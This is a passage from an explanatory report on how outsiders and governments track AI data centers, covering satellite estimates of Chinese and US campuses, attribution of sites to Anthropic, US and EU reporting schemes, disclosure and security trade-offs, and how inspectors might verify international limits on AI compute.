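The table's figures for every building depend on a less obvious assumption, that about 76% of the racks are in use. Epoch AI bases this on the reported rate for the whole Horinger district, and Huawei's own buildings might be fuller or emptier. The assumption explains why the figures for the first four buildings add up to only 216 MW, although their cooling equipment suggests 286 MW. If the three running buildings were completely full, they would have about 107,000 H100e, which is still within Cottier and Bye's error range.

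Cottier and Bye compared Horinger with Colossus 2 using the capacity Epoch AI then listed for Colossus 2. On the newer figure, Horinger has about 5.5% of Colossus 2's computing capacity but about 14% of its IT power. Horinger gets roughly 480 H100e per megawatt, while Colossus 2 gets almost 1,200, mainly because Huawei's chips do less work for the same electricity. China can build and power large campuses, but comparing Chinese and US AI capacity in megawatts would overstate China's.

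Observing one campus doesn't show how much AI compute a country has. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with over 24 GW of capacity, and Horinger's four densely cooled buildings are only about 1% of that. It also reports that published estimates of China's total differ by a factor of 15. Several of the largest landlords have never been publicly listed, and the biggest tenant doesn't file the kind of annual report that revealed so much about Applied Digital's leases.

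Chip supply is better evidence about China as a whole. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that Huawei is short of the high-bandwidth memory its AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. The estimate fits what the images of Horinger suggest and doesn't depend on finding every site. But it leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already have or rent abroad, so it isn't an upper limit on the compute available to Chinese AI developers.

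Larger Chinese sites may be coming. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the matter cited by TechNode (2026). At the speed Epoch AI assumes for the same chip in Building 6, the chips would add about 78,000 H100e, almost as much as Horinger has now. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use them to answer users' questions and has no current plans to train models on them. Satellite images could eventually confirm that the buildings exist, but not how DeepSeek intends to use the chips.

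### Which sites does Anthropic use?

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers with Fluidstack, an AI infrastructure company. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to spend $50B on US data center infrastructure* (2025) gives only the states of the first sites, Texas and New York. A year later the Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) mapped the data centers it could connect to Anthropic, in order to estimate the emissions from their electricity.

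The map is a useful test of how well outsiders can tie sites to a user, because they had a total to compare it with. Anthropic had contracts for about 15 GW of computing by October 2026, and the project could link between 5.9 and 9.6 GW of that, or 39 to 64%, to particular sites. Nobody outside could locate the remaining 5.4 to 9.1 GW, but it is not necessarily secret, since a supplier may promise capacity before deciding which building will provide it.

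The links that the project did find came mostly from documents. According to KIberblick's *Anthropics KI-Strom kommt 2028 fast nur aus Gas* (2026), the researchers used stock market filings, announcements by partners such as Amazon and SpaceX, and press reports. Collecting these scattered public disclosures is valuable, but it can't reveal a customer that every party has kept quiet about.

Epoch AI's labels for Anthropic's sites show how much depends on disclosure. It lists Anthropic as the user at New Carlisle, where Amazon had announced the arrangement. At a former coal plant in Barker, New York, one company owns the chips and Fluidstack leases the buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* describes the site as "likely used by Anthropic" because of reports that the chips there are Google TPUs meant for Anthropic. At Amazon's Canton site in Mississippi, Epoch AI marks Anthropic as "speculative".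 It has good images of Canton and a fairly precise estimate of the power, but neither identifies the user.

Mistakes about which company uses a data center would carry over into any estimates based on that information. The Better Data Center Project estimates that Anthropic's US sites will get 87% of their power from gas and 11% from coal in 2028, and emit 17 to 38 million tons of carbon dioxide that year. The range reflects uncertainty about how much power the sites will use, but not the possibility that a site attributed to Anthropic serves another company, in which case its emissions would belong to that company.

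The project also assumes that existing wind and solar farms will supply none of the additional demand, because grid operators usually meet new demand by running fossil fuel plants harder. Using the grid's average mix would give a lower share of gas and coal. According to KIberblick, Anthropic has not disputed the general direction of the findings. The company says on its website that much of the new power is natural gas, which is available quickly, and that it is working to add geothermal, wind and solar.

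A site's user can also change without any visible construction. *Anthropic Secures 300-Megawatt Compute Deal with SpaceX for Data Center* (Joshi, 2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity at the first Colossus site, more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Outsiders had spent a year counting that site's turbines, substations and cooling towers, but they learned who would be using its chips from Anthropic's announcement.

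### Which claims can outsiders check?

Outsiders have the best chance of checking a claim if it is about something outdoors and is specific enough to be proven false. "Fifteen turbines are running" is such a claim. "Steel structures are complete" is also about something outdoors, but it is vague enough that the company can later say it meant something else.

Disproving a claim is usually easier than confirming it. An image of an unfinished foundation rules out an opening next month, but an image of a finished building doesn't show that the computers inside are working. The table separates these two uses of the evidence.

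| Claim | What can disprove it | What would still be missing to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction has reached a certain stage | An image of the site taken after the claim | An agreed meaning for the stage |
| The site will open by a certain date | An image showing too much work left | Evidence that the computers are running |
| Only a certain number of turbines are running | One thermal image with more of them hot | Images from many different times |
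| Emissions are within the permit | A plume large enough to detect | Monitors at the smokestacks |
| The site has a certain power capacity | Far too little cooling or grid equipment | Permits or utility records |
| The site has a certain number of chips | Too little power to run them | Sales or delivery records |
| A certain company uses the site | Usually nothing visible | A contract, a filing or a statement by one of the parties |
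| The chips only answer users' questions | Nothing visible | Access to the operator's records or computers |

The claims toward the bottom of the table matter most to anyone who wants to know who is training the most capable models. An outsider can show that a building has too little power for the 100,000 chips its owner advertises. If the building has enough power, it could hold those chips, fewer of them, or a different kind, and the outsider would need records to find out which.

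## What do governments know, and how much of it reaches the public?

Public officials hold many records that outsiders lack, but these are spread across separate offices, and almost none cover chips or users. The one US federal scheme designed to collect the location and computing power of large AI clusters ended in January 2025, before its rules were final. Officials have since focused on electricity. Under their newest proposal, they would publish national totals but keep the figures for individual sites confidential.

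What governments know about data centers is divided among agencies. A county assessor, a state air regulator and a federal energy statistician each keep their own files, and none of them can simply open the others'. Utilities hold some of the most useful records, but their contracts with data centers are often confidential, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). Warren opened an investigation in December 2025 into how data centers affect household electricity bills, and three months later she was still asking a federal agency to find out how much power data centers use.

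The Commerce Department may know more about some AI chips abroad than about the same models in the United States. An exporter that needs a license to ship advanced chips has to name the buyer and the destination, but companies don't need a license to install them in the United States. Intelligence agencies have sharper satellite images than trackers can afford, and may also have human sources. But their findings on foreign data centers are mostly classified, and US law limits what they may collect about American companies.

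### The cluster reports of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closest to giving one federal office the facts that trackers want. It told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government question companies about industrial capacity that matters for defense.

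Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions. Its machines had to be in a single data center, their network connections had to be faster than 100 gigabits a second, and together they had to be capable of 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training. Dividing by the 8-bit speed of an H100 converts that last figure into the unit that trackers use:

- 10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100e

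The order did not specify the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so a company that counted 16-bit operations could have argued that the threshold was about 101,000 H100s.

The phrase "a single data center" was also open to interpretation. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings at Google's Omaha site, which both opened while the order was in force, have about 40,000 and 48,000 H100e. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they are well over it.

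In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The rule kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second for clusters, and the department expected no more than 15 companies to reach either that threshold or a separate one for very large training runs. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The public probably lost little directly, because the Defense Production Act lets the government keep companies' answers confidential. Officials lost more, because there is no later federal scheme for asking companies where their AI clusters are and how much computing capacity those clusters have.

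### Asking data centers about their energy use

*Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, traces the Energy Department's statistical agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), to the oil embargo of 1973. At the time, the federal government relied on figures that energy companies volunteered, and many people doubted that the oil shortage was real. Congress responded by giving federal officials the power to collect energy data from companies, and in 1976 it set up the office that became EIA.

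Maksimov argues that data centers have created a similar gap. A 2024 study of 13 major operators found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's. Amazon could publish a single electricity total for its data centers, warehouses and grocery stores.

In 2024, EIA used emergency authority to start a survey of cryptocurrency mines, which are also data centers but run different chips. Kearney reported for Reuters that EIA halted the survey after two mining companies sued and called it rushed and invasive.

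The agency was more cautious with AI. In March 2026 it announced three voluntary pilot studies, with online surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies that operated data centers in those places and asked each for figures on at least one site. A company with 20 data centers could satisfy the request by reporting on one of them, perhaps a small one.

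The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, cooling and "server metrics". In an April letter to Warren, EIA (2026) also mentioned on-site generation and power usage effectiveness, and said that each company would get only some of the questions. The results would not count as official statistics. Tristan Abbey, the agency's administrator, planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by September 30.

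On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, for every US data center with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) gives the details from the Federal Register notice. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend about 8.7 hours a year each on the form, at a total cost of about $1.16 million. Expense is not a serious objection, since a single large campus costs far more. The survey would start in 2027 and ask about the previous year. Comments close on January 26, 2027, and the form still needs approval from the White House budget office.

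EIA did not state in the notice whether answering would be mandatory, according to Voltgrid News. It probably would be, since Abbey told Warren in April that EIA planned a mandatory survey after the pilots. A 1974 law also lets EIA demand data from facilities that consume a lot of energy, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Whether the survey is mandatory matters because few facilities gave usable answers to the agency's earlier voluntary pilot.

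EIA would publish the results only in aggregate, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. The law allows the answers to be used only for statistical purposes, which keeps them from other officials as well as the public. A regulator checking whether a company had exceeded a limit on computing could not get that company's form from EIA unless the company consented.

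A national total for data center electricity use wouldn't reveal even the largest AI campuses. The New Carlisle campus in Indiana has 1,037 MW of IT power, or about 1,240 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. If it uses 60 to 80% of that capacity on average, it consumes 6.5 to 8.7 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The Congressional Research Service estimates that all US data centers consumed about 176 TWh in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency. New Carlisle would make up 4 to 5% of that total, and a smaller share of today's. Someone who saw the national figure rise by 8 TWh couldn't tell whether one large campus had opened or hundreds of small sites had grown slightly.

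### Registering loads of 50 MW or more

Grid officials want facts about individual sites because data centers can disturb the power supply of a whole region. Maksimov describes a case in Virginia in which a voltage fluctuation made 60 data centers switch to their own generators at the same time. The grid suddenly had too much electricity, and its operators had to cut power plant output quickly to prevent wider outages.

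Utilities learn a customer's peak demand when the customer applies for a connection, but they can't tell from that figure how the site will behave in such an event. On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert about data centers at its highest level. The first action NERC called for was collecting detailed information on them.

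In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which has to approve NERC's standards, told NERC to write mandatory ones for data centers and other computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC's August draft had separate registrations for the owner and the operator of a computing load and raised the thresholds to 50 MW, according to the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). The standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), and NERC submitted them to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

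The standards would cover data centers that draw at least 50 MW through a connection of 100 kilovolts or more, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Maksimov expects registration to give grid operators computer models of each site, the settings that make it disconnect, and real-time readings of its consumption. Separate entries for owner and operator would also make it somewhat clearer who does what at a site like Abilene, though neither entry would have to name the AI developer whose models run there.

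FERC has also approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry, 商傳媒 reports. It applies in the region of PJM, the grid operator that serves Northern Virginia and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle. But in October FERC rejected most of PJM's wider proposal for large loads, partly because a plan to cut off those without matching new generation intruded on the states' authority (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The division of power between states and the federal government is one reason no single office has complete information.

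A registry also has to keep up with changes of plan, because a utility may know years in advance that a developer wants 500 MW without knowing whether it will ever use that much power. In a filing to FERC the same month, the Energy Department argued that continuously tracking whether a project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is cancelled would help charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

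The public could end up learning more from an older form than from the new ones. Utilities and other power companies file Form 861 with EIA every year, and EIA publishes the data. The House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1, 2026, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026), and the White House welcomed its arrival on the president's desk in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) has a section on collecting data about "computational load entities". According to 商傳媒, it requires EIA to add computing loads to Form 861.

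If EIA publishes the new figures for each utility, the figure for a small utility with one giant data center will in effect show how much electricity that data center buys. EIA could prevent this by withholding such figures. The form would not count electricity that the utility didn't sell, such as the output of a data center's own gas turbines.

Members of Congress have proposed several other schemes. Senator Richard Durbin's *S. 4213* (2026), introduced in March, would have operators report to their state or to EIA. A House bill would make AI data centers above 50 MW report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

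Representative Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act would do more for residents. Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, reports that EIA would have to publish information about existing and proposed data centers. Operators would have to disclose who owns a site, how much energy and water it uses, and whether the owners have signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials. A company that withheld the information or misled EIA could be fined up to $1 million a day. Edwards does not list chips or users among the required disclosures.

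### The European Union's database

The European Union (EU) started collecting such data earlier, and from much smaller sites. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, except those that serve only defense or civil protection. Under a European Commission regulation of March 2024, owners and operators report their names and the site's municipality, floor area, installed IT power, and energy and water use. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every May.

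The Commission estimated in its first technical report on the scheme that only about a third of the data centers required to report had done so. A legal duty to report therefore does not guarantee a complete list, at least in the early years.

The directive requires operators to publish their figures, except for trade secrets and other confidential information. But the regulation treats every entry for an individual data center as commercially confidential, and the Commission publishes only totals for each country and for the EU. National officials can see the individual entries, but even they don't learn which AI developer uses a site.

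In September 2026 the Commission proposed a sustainability label for data centers, to prepare for minimum performance standards (Holt (2026), in *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water*). A label for an individual site would give the public some information that the database now withholds. It would mainly compare how efficiently sites use energy and water, so two sites with the same rating could have very different computing capacities.

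The table compares the main schemes, including the ones that have ended or are not yet in force.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Minimum size | Who can read individual entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reports (ordered in 2023, revoked in 2025) | Companies with large clusters | Existence, location, computing power | 10²⁰ operations a second | Commerce Department |
| EIA pilots (2026, voluntary) | Operators in selected regions | Energy use, cooling, servers, on-site generation | None announced | EIA |
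| Form EIA-872 (proposed for 2027) | Data centers | Energy use, site characteristics | 1 MW of IT power | EIA, for statistics only |
| NERC standards (awaiting FERC's approval) | Owners and operators of computing loads | Technical data on how the load behaves | 50 MW, at 100 kilovolts or more | Grid operators and planners |
| Large-load registry | Utilities | Their largest customers | 50 MW | Grid officials |
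| Form 861 (current version) | Utilities and other power companies | Electricity sales and other company data | None per customer | Everyone, but entries cover utilities and not their customers |
| EU database | Owners and operators | Energy, water, IT power, floor area | 500 kilowatts of IT power | Commission and national officials |

### What an official would still not know

An American official who could read every current and proposed federal form for New Carlisle would know Amazon's name, the site's peak demand, its yearly electricity use and how it responds to a grid disturbance. The official might also see a server count, since the pilots asked for server metrics, but EIA has not yet published the questions for the new form. The official would probably not learn from the forms that the site runs Anthropic's models, or how much of it Anthropic rents.

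Electricity is also an unreliable way to decide which sites matter for AI. The next table converts the power thresholds into computing capacity, using the figures for Nvidia's GB300 and Rubin chips from the earlier 100 MW example. The 50 MW threshold refers to the whole site's demand, so its conversion uses an assumed peak PUE of 1.4.

| Threshold | Computing capacity with GB300 chips | With Rubin chips |
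|---|---|---|
| 500 kilowatts of IT power (EU) | 590 H100e | 1,230 H100e |
| 1 MW of IT power (Form EIA-872) | 1,180 H100e | 2,460 H100e |
| 50 MW of facility power (NERC) | 42,000 H100e | 88,000 H100e |

The lower thresholds would capture any site that could matter for training frontier models, along with many ordinary data centers. NERC's 50 MW threshold could miss some of these sites. A cluster of 50,500 H100e, the level in the 2023 order, needs about 60 MW of facility power with GB300 chips but only about 29 MW with Rubin chips, so the newer cluster would fall below the threshold despite having the same peak speed. As chips improve, a fixed power threshold will miss increasingly powerful clusters.

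Officials would have to lower a power threshold over time to keep the list complete. A threshold in operations per second has the opposite problem, because it covers more sites every year, including many no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI currently estimates Colossus 2 at about 29 times the threshold in the 2023 order. Officials would have to raise such a threshold regularly to keep the list short.

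An official or grid operator with detailed, real-time electricity data might be able to tell whether a site mostly does training or inference, which satellite images can't show. Maksimov explains that a site's demand can jump or fall in less than a second during training, as the chips alternate between computing and saving their progress. Demand from inference is steadier and follows users' daily habits.

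This would work best at a site with a single use, since several customers' work may be mixed behind one meter. Batteries can also smooth out sudden changes in demand. Maksimov wants companies to report the electricity for training and inference separately, which would be more direct. Officials would then need a way to check these reports, and they could at least use a load profile to catch a company that claimed to do only inference at a site where demand swung like a training cluster's.

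### Would a public map be dangerous?

Plots and attacks against data centers support the security argument against publishing their locations. In 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texas man who had tried to buy explosives from an undercover agent to blow up an Amazon data center in Ashburn, Virginia. According to prosecutors, Pendley sent an informant a list of data center addresses and hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet". He pleaded guilty and received a 10-year sentence. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

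Espionage is a stronger reason to hide which AI companies use a data center than to hide where it is. An AI model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, have to be on the machines that run it. A spy who knew which buildings held a particular company's models would know whose technicians to recruit and which equipment deliveries to tamper with. A map showing which buildings Anthropic or OpenAI uses would help a spy do this much more than a map of large buildings.

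Companies also want to keep their plans from competitors. A rival that knew a site's capacity, chips and opening date could estimate when its owner would be able to start a larger training run. The EU accepted a version of this argument when it classed every site's entry as commercially sensitive, including figures such as water use, from which a rival could learn little about an AI developer's plans.

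Statisticians have a different reason for secrecy, which is that companies are more likely to answer fully, and less likely to sue, if the agency promises not to publish their answers or pass them to a regulator. EIA had reason to worry about this after its dispute with the cryptocurrency miners. A survey that publishes only aggregates but gets nearly complete answers could be more useful to an energy planner than a public list missing half the sites.

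Critics of secrecy reply that the largest sites are visible anyway. Epoch AI publishes many of their locations, and construction workers and neighbors know about the rest. A country that can attack a data center with drones probably has satellite images too. Pendley had no such resources and still found a list of addresses. Keeping a gigawatt campus off an official map would do little to protect it from either kind of attacker.

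But this reply applies only to location and approximate size. It doesn't justify publishing detailed electrical plans, which could show an attacker where the least damage would stop the most computers. It is also weaker for the hundreds of smaller sites inside ordinary buildings, because outsiders haven't found many of them. Compiling scattered public records into one map also saves an attacker some work.

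EIA's treatment of power plants is a counterexample to blanket secrecy. The agency uses Form 860 to collect data on plants of 1 MW or more, the same threshold it proposes for data centers. It publishes each plant's name, owner, location and capacity, and the list includes planned generators. Power plants are also attractive targets for attack, and they are at least as important to the public as data centers. If the government can publish these basic facts about power plants, it needs a more specific reason to withhold them about data centers.

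Officials could also receive full reports and publish only part of them, or publish them later. Delay protects commercial secrets well, since a planned opening date is of little use to a competitor once the site has opened. It protects less against sabotage, because the building will still be in the same place in two years. Delay may also make the reports useless to residents, who need to know the developer's name and the site's planned power use before their council votes.

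It would probably be better to have different disclosure rules for different facts. The location, the owner of the buildings and the approximate power could be public from the time of the permit application, as they already are for some sites. Chip counts could go to officials promptly and to the public as national totals. The names of users are a harder case because they are valuable both to spies and to anyone who wants to know who is training frontier models. There is therefore a stronger case for limiting them to officials with a specific need.

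Confidential reporting carries a security risk, because a government file listing every large site with its chips and users would be a better target for spies than any of the separate records that exist now. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check data on about 21.5 million people. Officials who compile a file on AI computing, whether for national rules or for international inspectors, would have to protect it better than that agency protected its data.

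## Could outsiders verify a limit on AI compute?

To check a limit on AI compute, inspectors would need to confirm that every data center a company or state has declared matches its description, and search for data centers that nobody has declared. Nuclear inspectors call the first task checking a declaration's *correctness* and the second checking its *completeness*, and they learned from Iraq why completeness matters. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and found no diversion, while Iraq was working on uranium enrichment at undeclared sites.

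Satellite images and permits are useful for checking large declared sites but less useful for finding undeclared ones, especially those below about 10 MW. How much this matters depends on how low the limit is.

### Proposals that depend on a list of sites

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed draft agreements. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work toward superintelligence, and proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

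Several proposals followed in 2026. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds ways to check a ban on certain kinds of research. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a blog post for general readers, describes a slowdown that the two countries would verify after a serious AI incident. Under all of these proposals, auditors or inspectors would first need a list of sites, or at least of the organizations that run them.

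Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight earlier proposals, four of which set numerical limits. The strictest ban is the one at 10²⁴ operations, and two others, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, set theirs at 10²⁷. That thousandfold difference determines how small a hidden site inspectors would have to worry about. The time a cluster needs to reach a limit is:

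- Time = limit ÷ (number of H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5)

The 0.5 means that the chips do useful work at half their peak speed. Scher and colleagues make the same assumption when they estimate training costs.

| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 H100e | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | 32 years |
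| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 3 hours | 4 months |

Inspectors could concentrate on clusters of tens of thousands of chips under the 10²⁷ limit, but would also have to find clusters of a few hundred under the 10²⁴ limit. Even the two proposals with the 10²⁷ limit would require licenses for much smaller clusters, starting at 10¹⁷ operations a second in one (about 50 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic) and 10¹⁸ in the other (about 500 H100e).

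### Checking a declared site

Suppose a country declares a data center with 100,000 H100s. An analyst with satellite images could confirm that the building exists, that it has enough cooling and grid equipment for that many chips, and that nobody has added a second hall since the last declaration. The Federation of American Scientists recommends images for this kind of check and notes that the IAEA already has an imagery team for nuclear sites. Public permits would also help.

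But the chip count would remain a rough estimate, so a country could understate it considerably without the images contradicting it.

Inspectors could settle the number by going inside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system that needs no new technology:

1. Each country reports where its AI chips are, and a central registry records their owners and locations.
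2. Inspectors visit the sites and look for a random sample of the registered chips.
3. Cameras and controls at the exits show whether anyone moves chips between visits.
4. Inspectors compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw.

Sampling works well for detecting large diversions. If 1,000 of the 100,000 declared chips were missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only ten were missing, the same check would have about a 3% chance. Inspectors would also need chip identifiers that are hard to copy, because an ordinary serial number is weak evidence that a chip is the one declared.

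The electricity comparison is weaker at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI and ordinary servers, because many combinations could draw the same power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking that a declared data center has no hidden rooms with undeclared chips, which would also require someone on site.

Inspections require a government to let foreigners into buildings that may hold trade secrets or classified networks. Scher and Thiergart rate them as technically easy but politically difficult, and advise countries not to put AI chips in sensitive military facilities, where inspectors would have the most trouble getting in.

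### Searching for an undeclared site

A server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip, so 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW before cooling. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the whole site would need roughly 150 to 180 MW. Before cooling, 10,000 H100s draw about 13 MW, and 1,000 draw about 1.3 MW.

The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings of the main search methods at each of these scales, for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

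| Cluster | Approximate power | Satellite images | Aircraft or drones | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 130 MW | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 H100e | 13 MW | Work | Work | Work partly |
| 1,000 H100e | 1.3 MW | Fail | Work partly | Work partly |
| 100 H100e | 0.13 MW | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Cooperation needed | | None | Permission to fly | Access to utilities' data |

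Satellite images are no longer useful for finding AI data centers below about 10 MW because the cooling equipment doesn't look unusual. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs large cooling towers or a water-cooled chiller plant. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is suspicious. For 1,000 H100s, designers usually choose air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

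The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a computer program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four, between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Finding data centers across a country is also harder than recognizing one in a picture, because a search covers many ordinary buildings. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 industrial buildings, someone would have to check 1,000 false alarms.

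The Federation of American Scientists is much less confident about finding even very large sites from images alone, and open trackers have so far located only about half of the world's AI compute. The 10 MW figure is therefore best understood as the smallest size at which a data center is recognizable as one. An intelligence agency with better images might recognize smaller sites, but no public evidence shows how much smaller.

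Electricity records can give inspectors a list of places to visit, but they can't identify AI chips. A data center draws a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. The records also miss power that a site generates for itself. According to the Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), the largest projects that companies proposed in the first half of 2026 would be entirely off the grid, so even complete utility records would leave out some of the biggest lawful sites.

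Infrared images could add evidence of heat, and ground sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors. Ground sensors have to be close to the building, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a region.

Koopmanschap and Barten give lower ratings for sites that a government is trying to hide. They expect satellites, aircraft and electricity records to work only partly at 100,000 H100e and to fail at 10,000. They still think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide, though nobody could rule one out with full confidence. They say concealment needs much more study, so these ratings are rough judgments.

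### People who know about a site

Human sources can reveal a site whatever the building looks like. A large project needs electricians, cooling technicians, chip buyers and AI researchers, any of whom might talk. Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modeled on a program at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so human sources also become less effective as the cluster shrinks, but probably less abruptly than satellite images do.

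Inspectors would need a legal right to follow up on a tip. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other monitoring equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. It lets a member state request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, which can't refuse. An AI agreement could copy this rule, but no country has ever requested such an inspection, so it's unclear whether governments would dare to use the rule against a major power.

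Some AI research uses too little compute for any of these methods to detect. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100e. Eight H100e is half of what Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let anyone own without monitoring. Such a limit could restrict large training runs, but governments would need other ways to control research on better training methods.

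### The same compute with less power

A given amount of computing needs less electricity every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold annually. At that rate, work that now takes 100,000 H100s and 130 MW would need about 50 MW in two years and about 12 MW in five. A cluster that needs a conspicuous site today would by then be nearly small enough that satellite images no longer help to find it.

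Nvidia's recent chips show the same trend, although they have improved more slowly than that in 8-bit arithmetic. Providing 100,000 H100e takes about 145 MW of IT power with H100s but only 41 MW with Rubins, assuming the same overheads as in the earlier 100 MW example.

Better training methods also reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, by about threefold a year according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. If both rates hold, the power needed to train such a model would fall almost fivefold a year (1.6 × 3 = 4.8), from 130 MW to less than 6 MW in two years. Companies are also learning to spread one training run over several data centers, so the size of any single building may become a poorer guide to what its owner can train.

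Governments would find it easier to restrict only the most capable models of the day than to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability. Developers with more chips can also use the better methods, so the leading models will probably still come from very large sites. To hold everyone below a fixed level, governments would have to lower the compute limit repeatedly as methods improve, and each reduction would bring in smaller sites that are harder to find.

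### How many data centers would inspectors have to visit?

The best-known count, *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), is now old. It estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, including 110 to 225 above 100 MW. These are 70% intervals, with an estimated 30% chance that the true number was outside each range. The report relied mostly on data from the United States and Europe, and its conclusions may not fit China. It also counted data centers of every kind, and only a small fraction of the large ones were likely to hold many AI chips.

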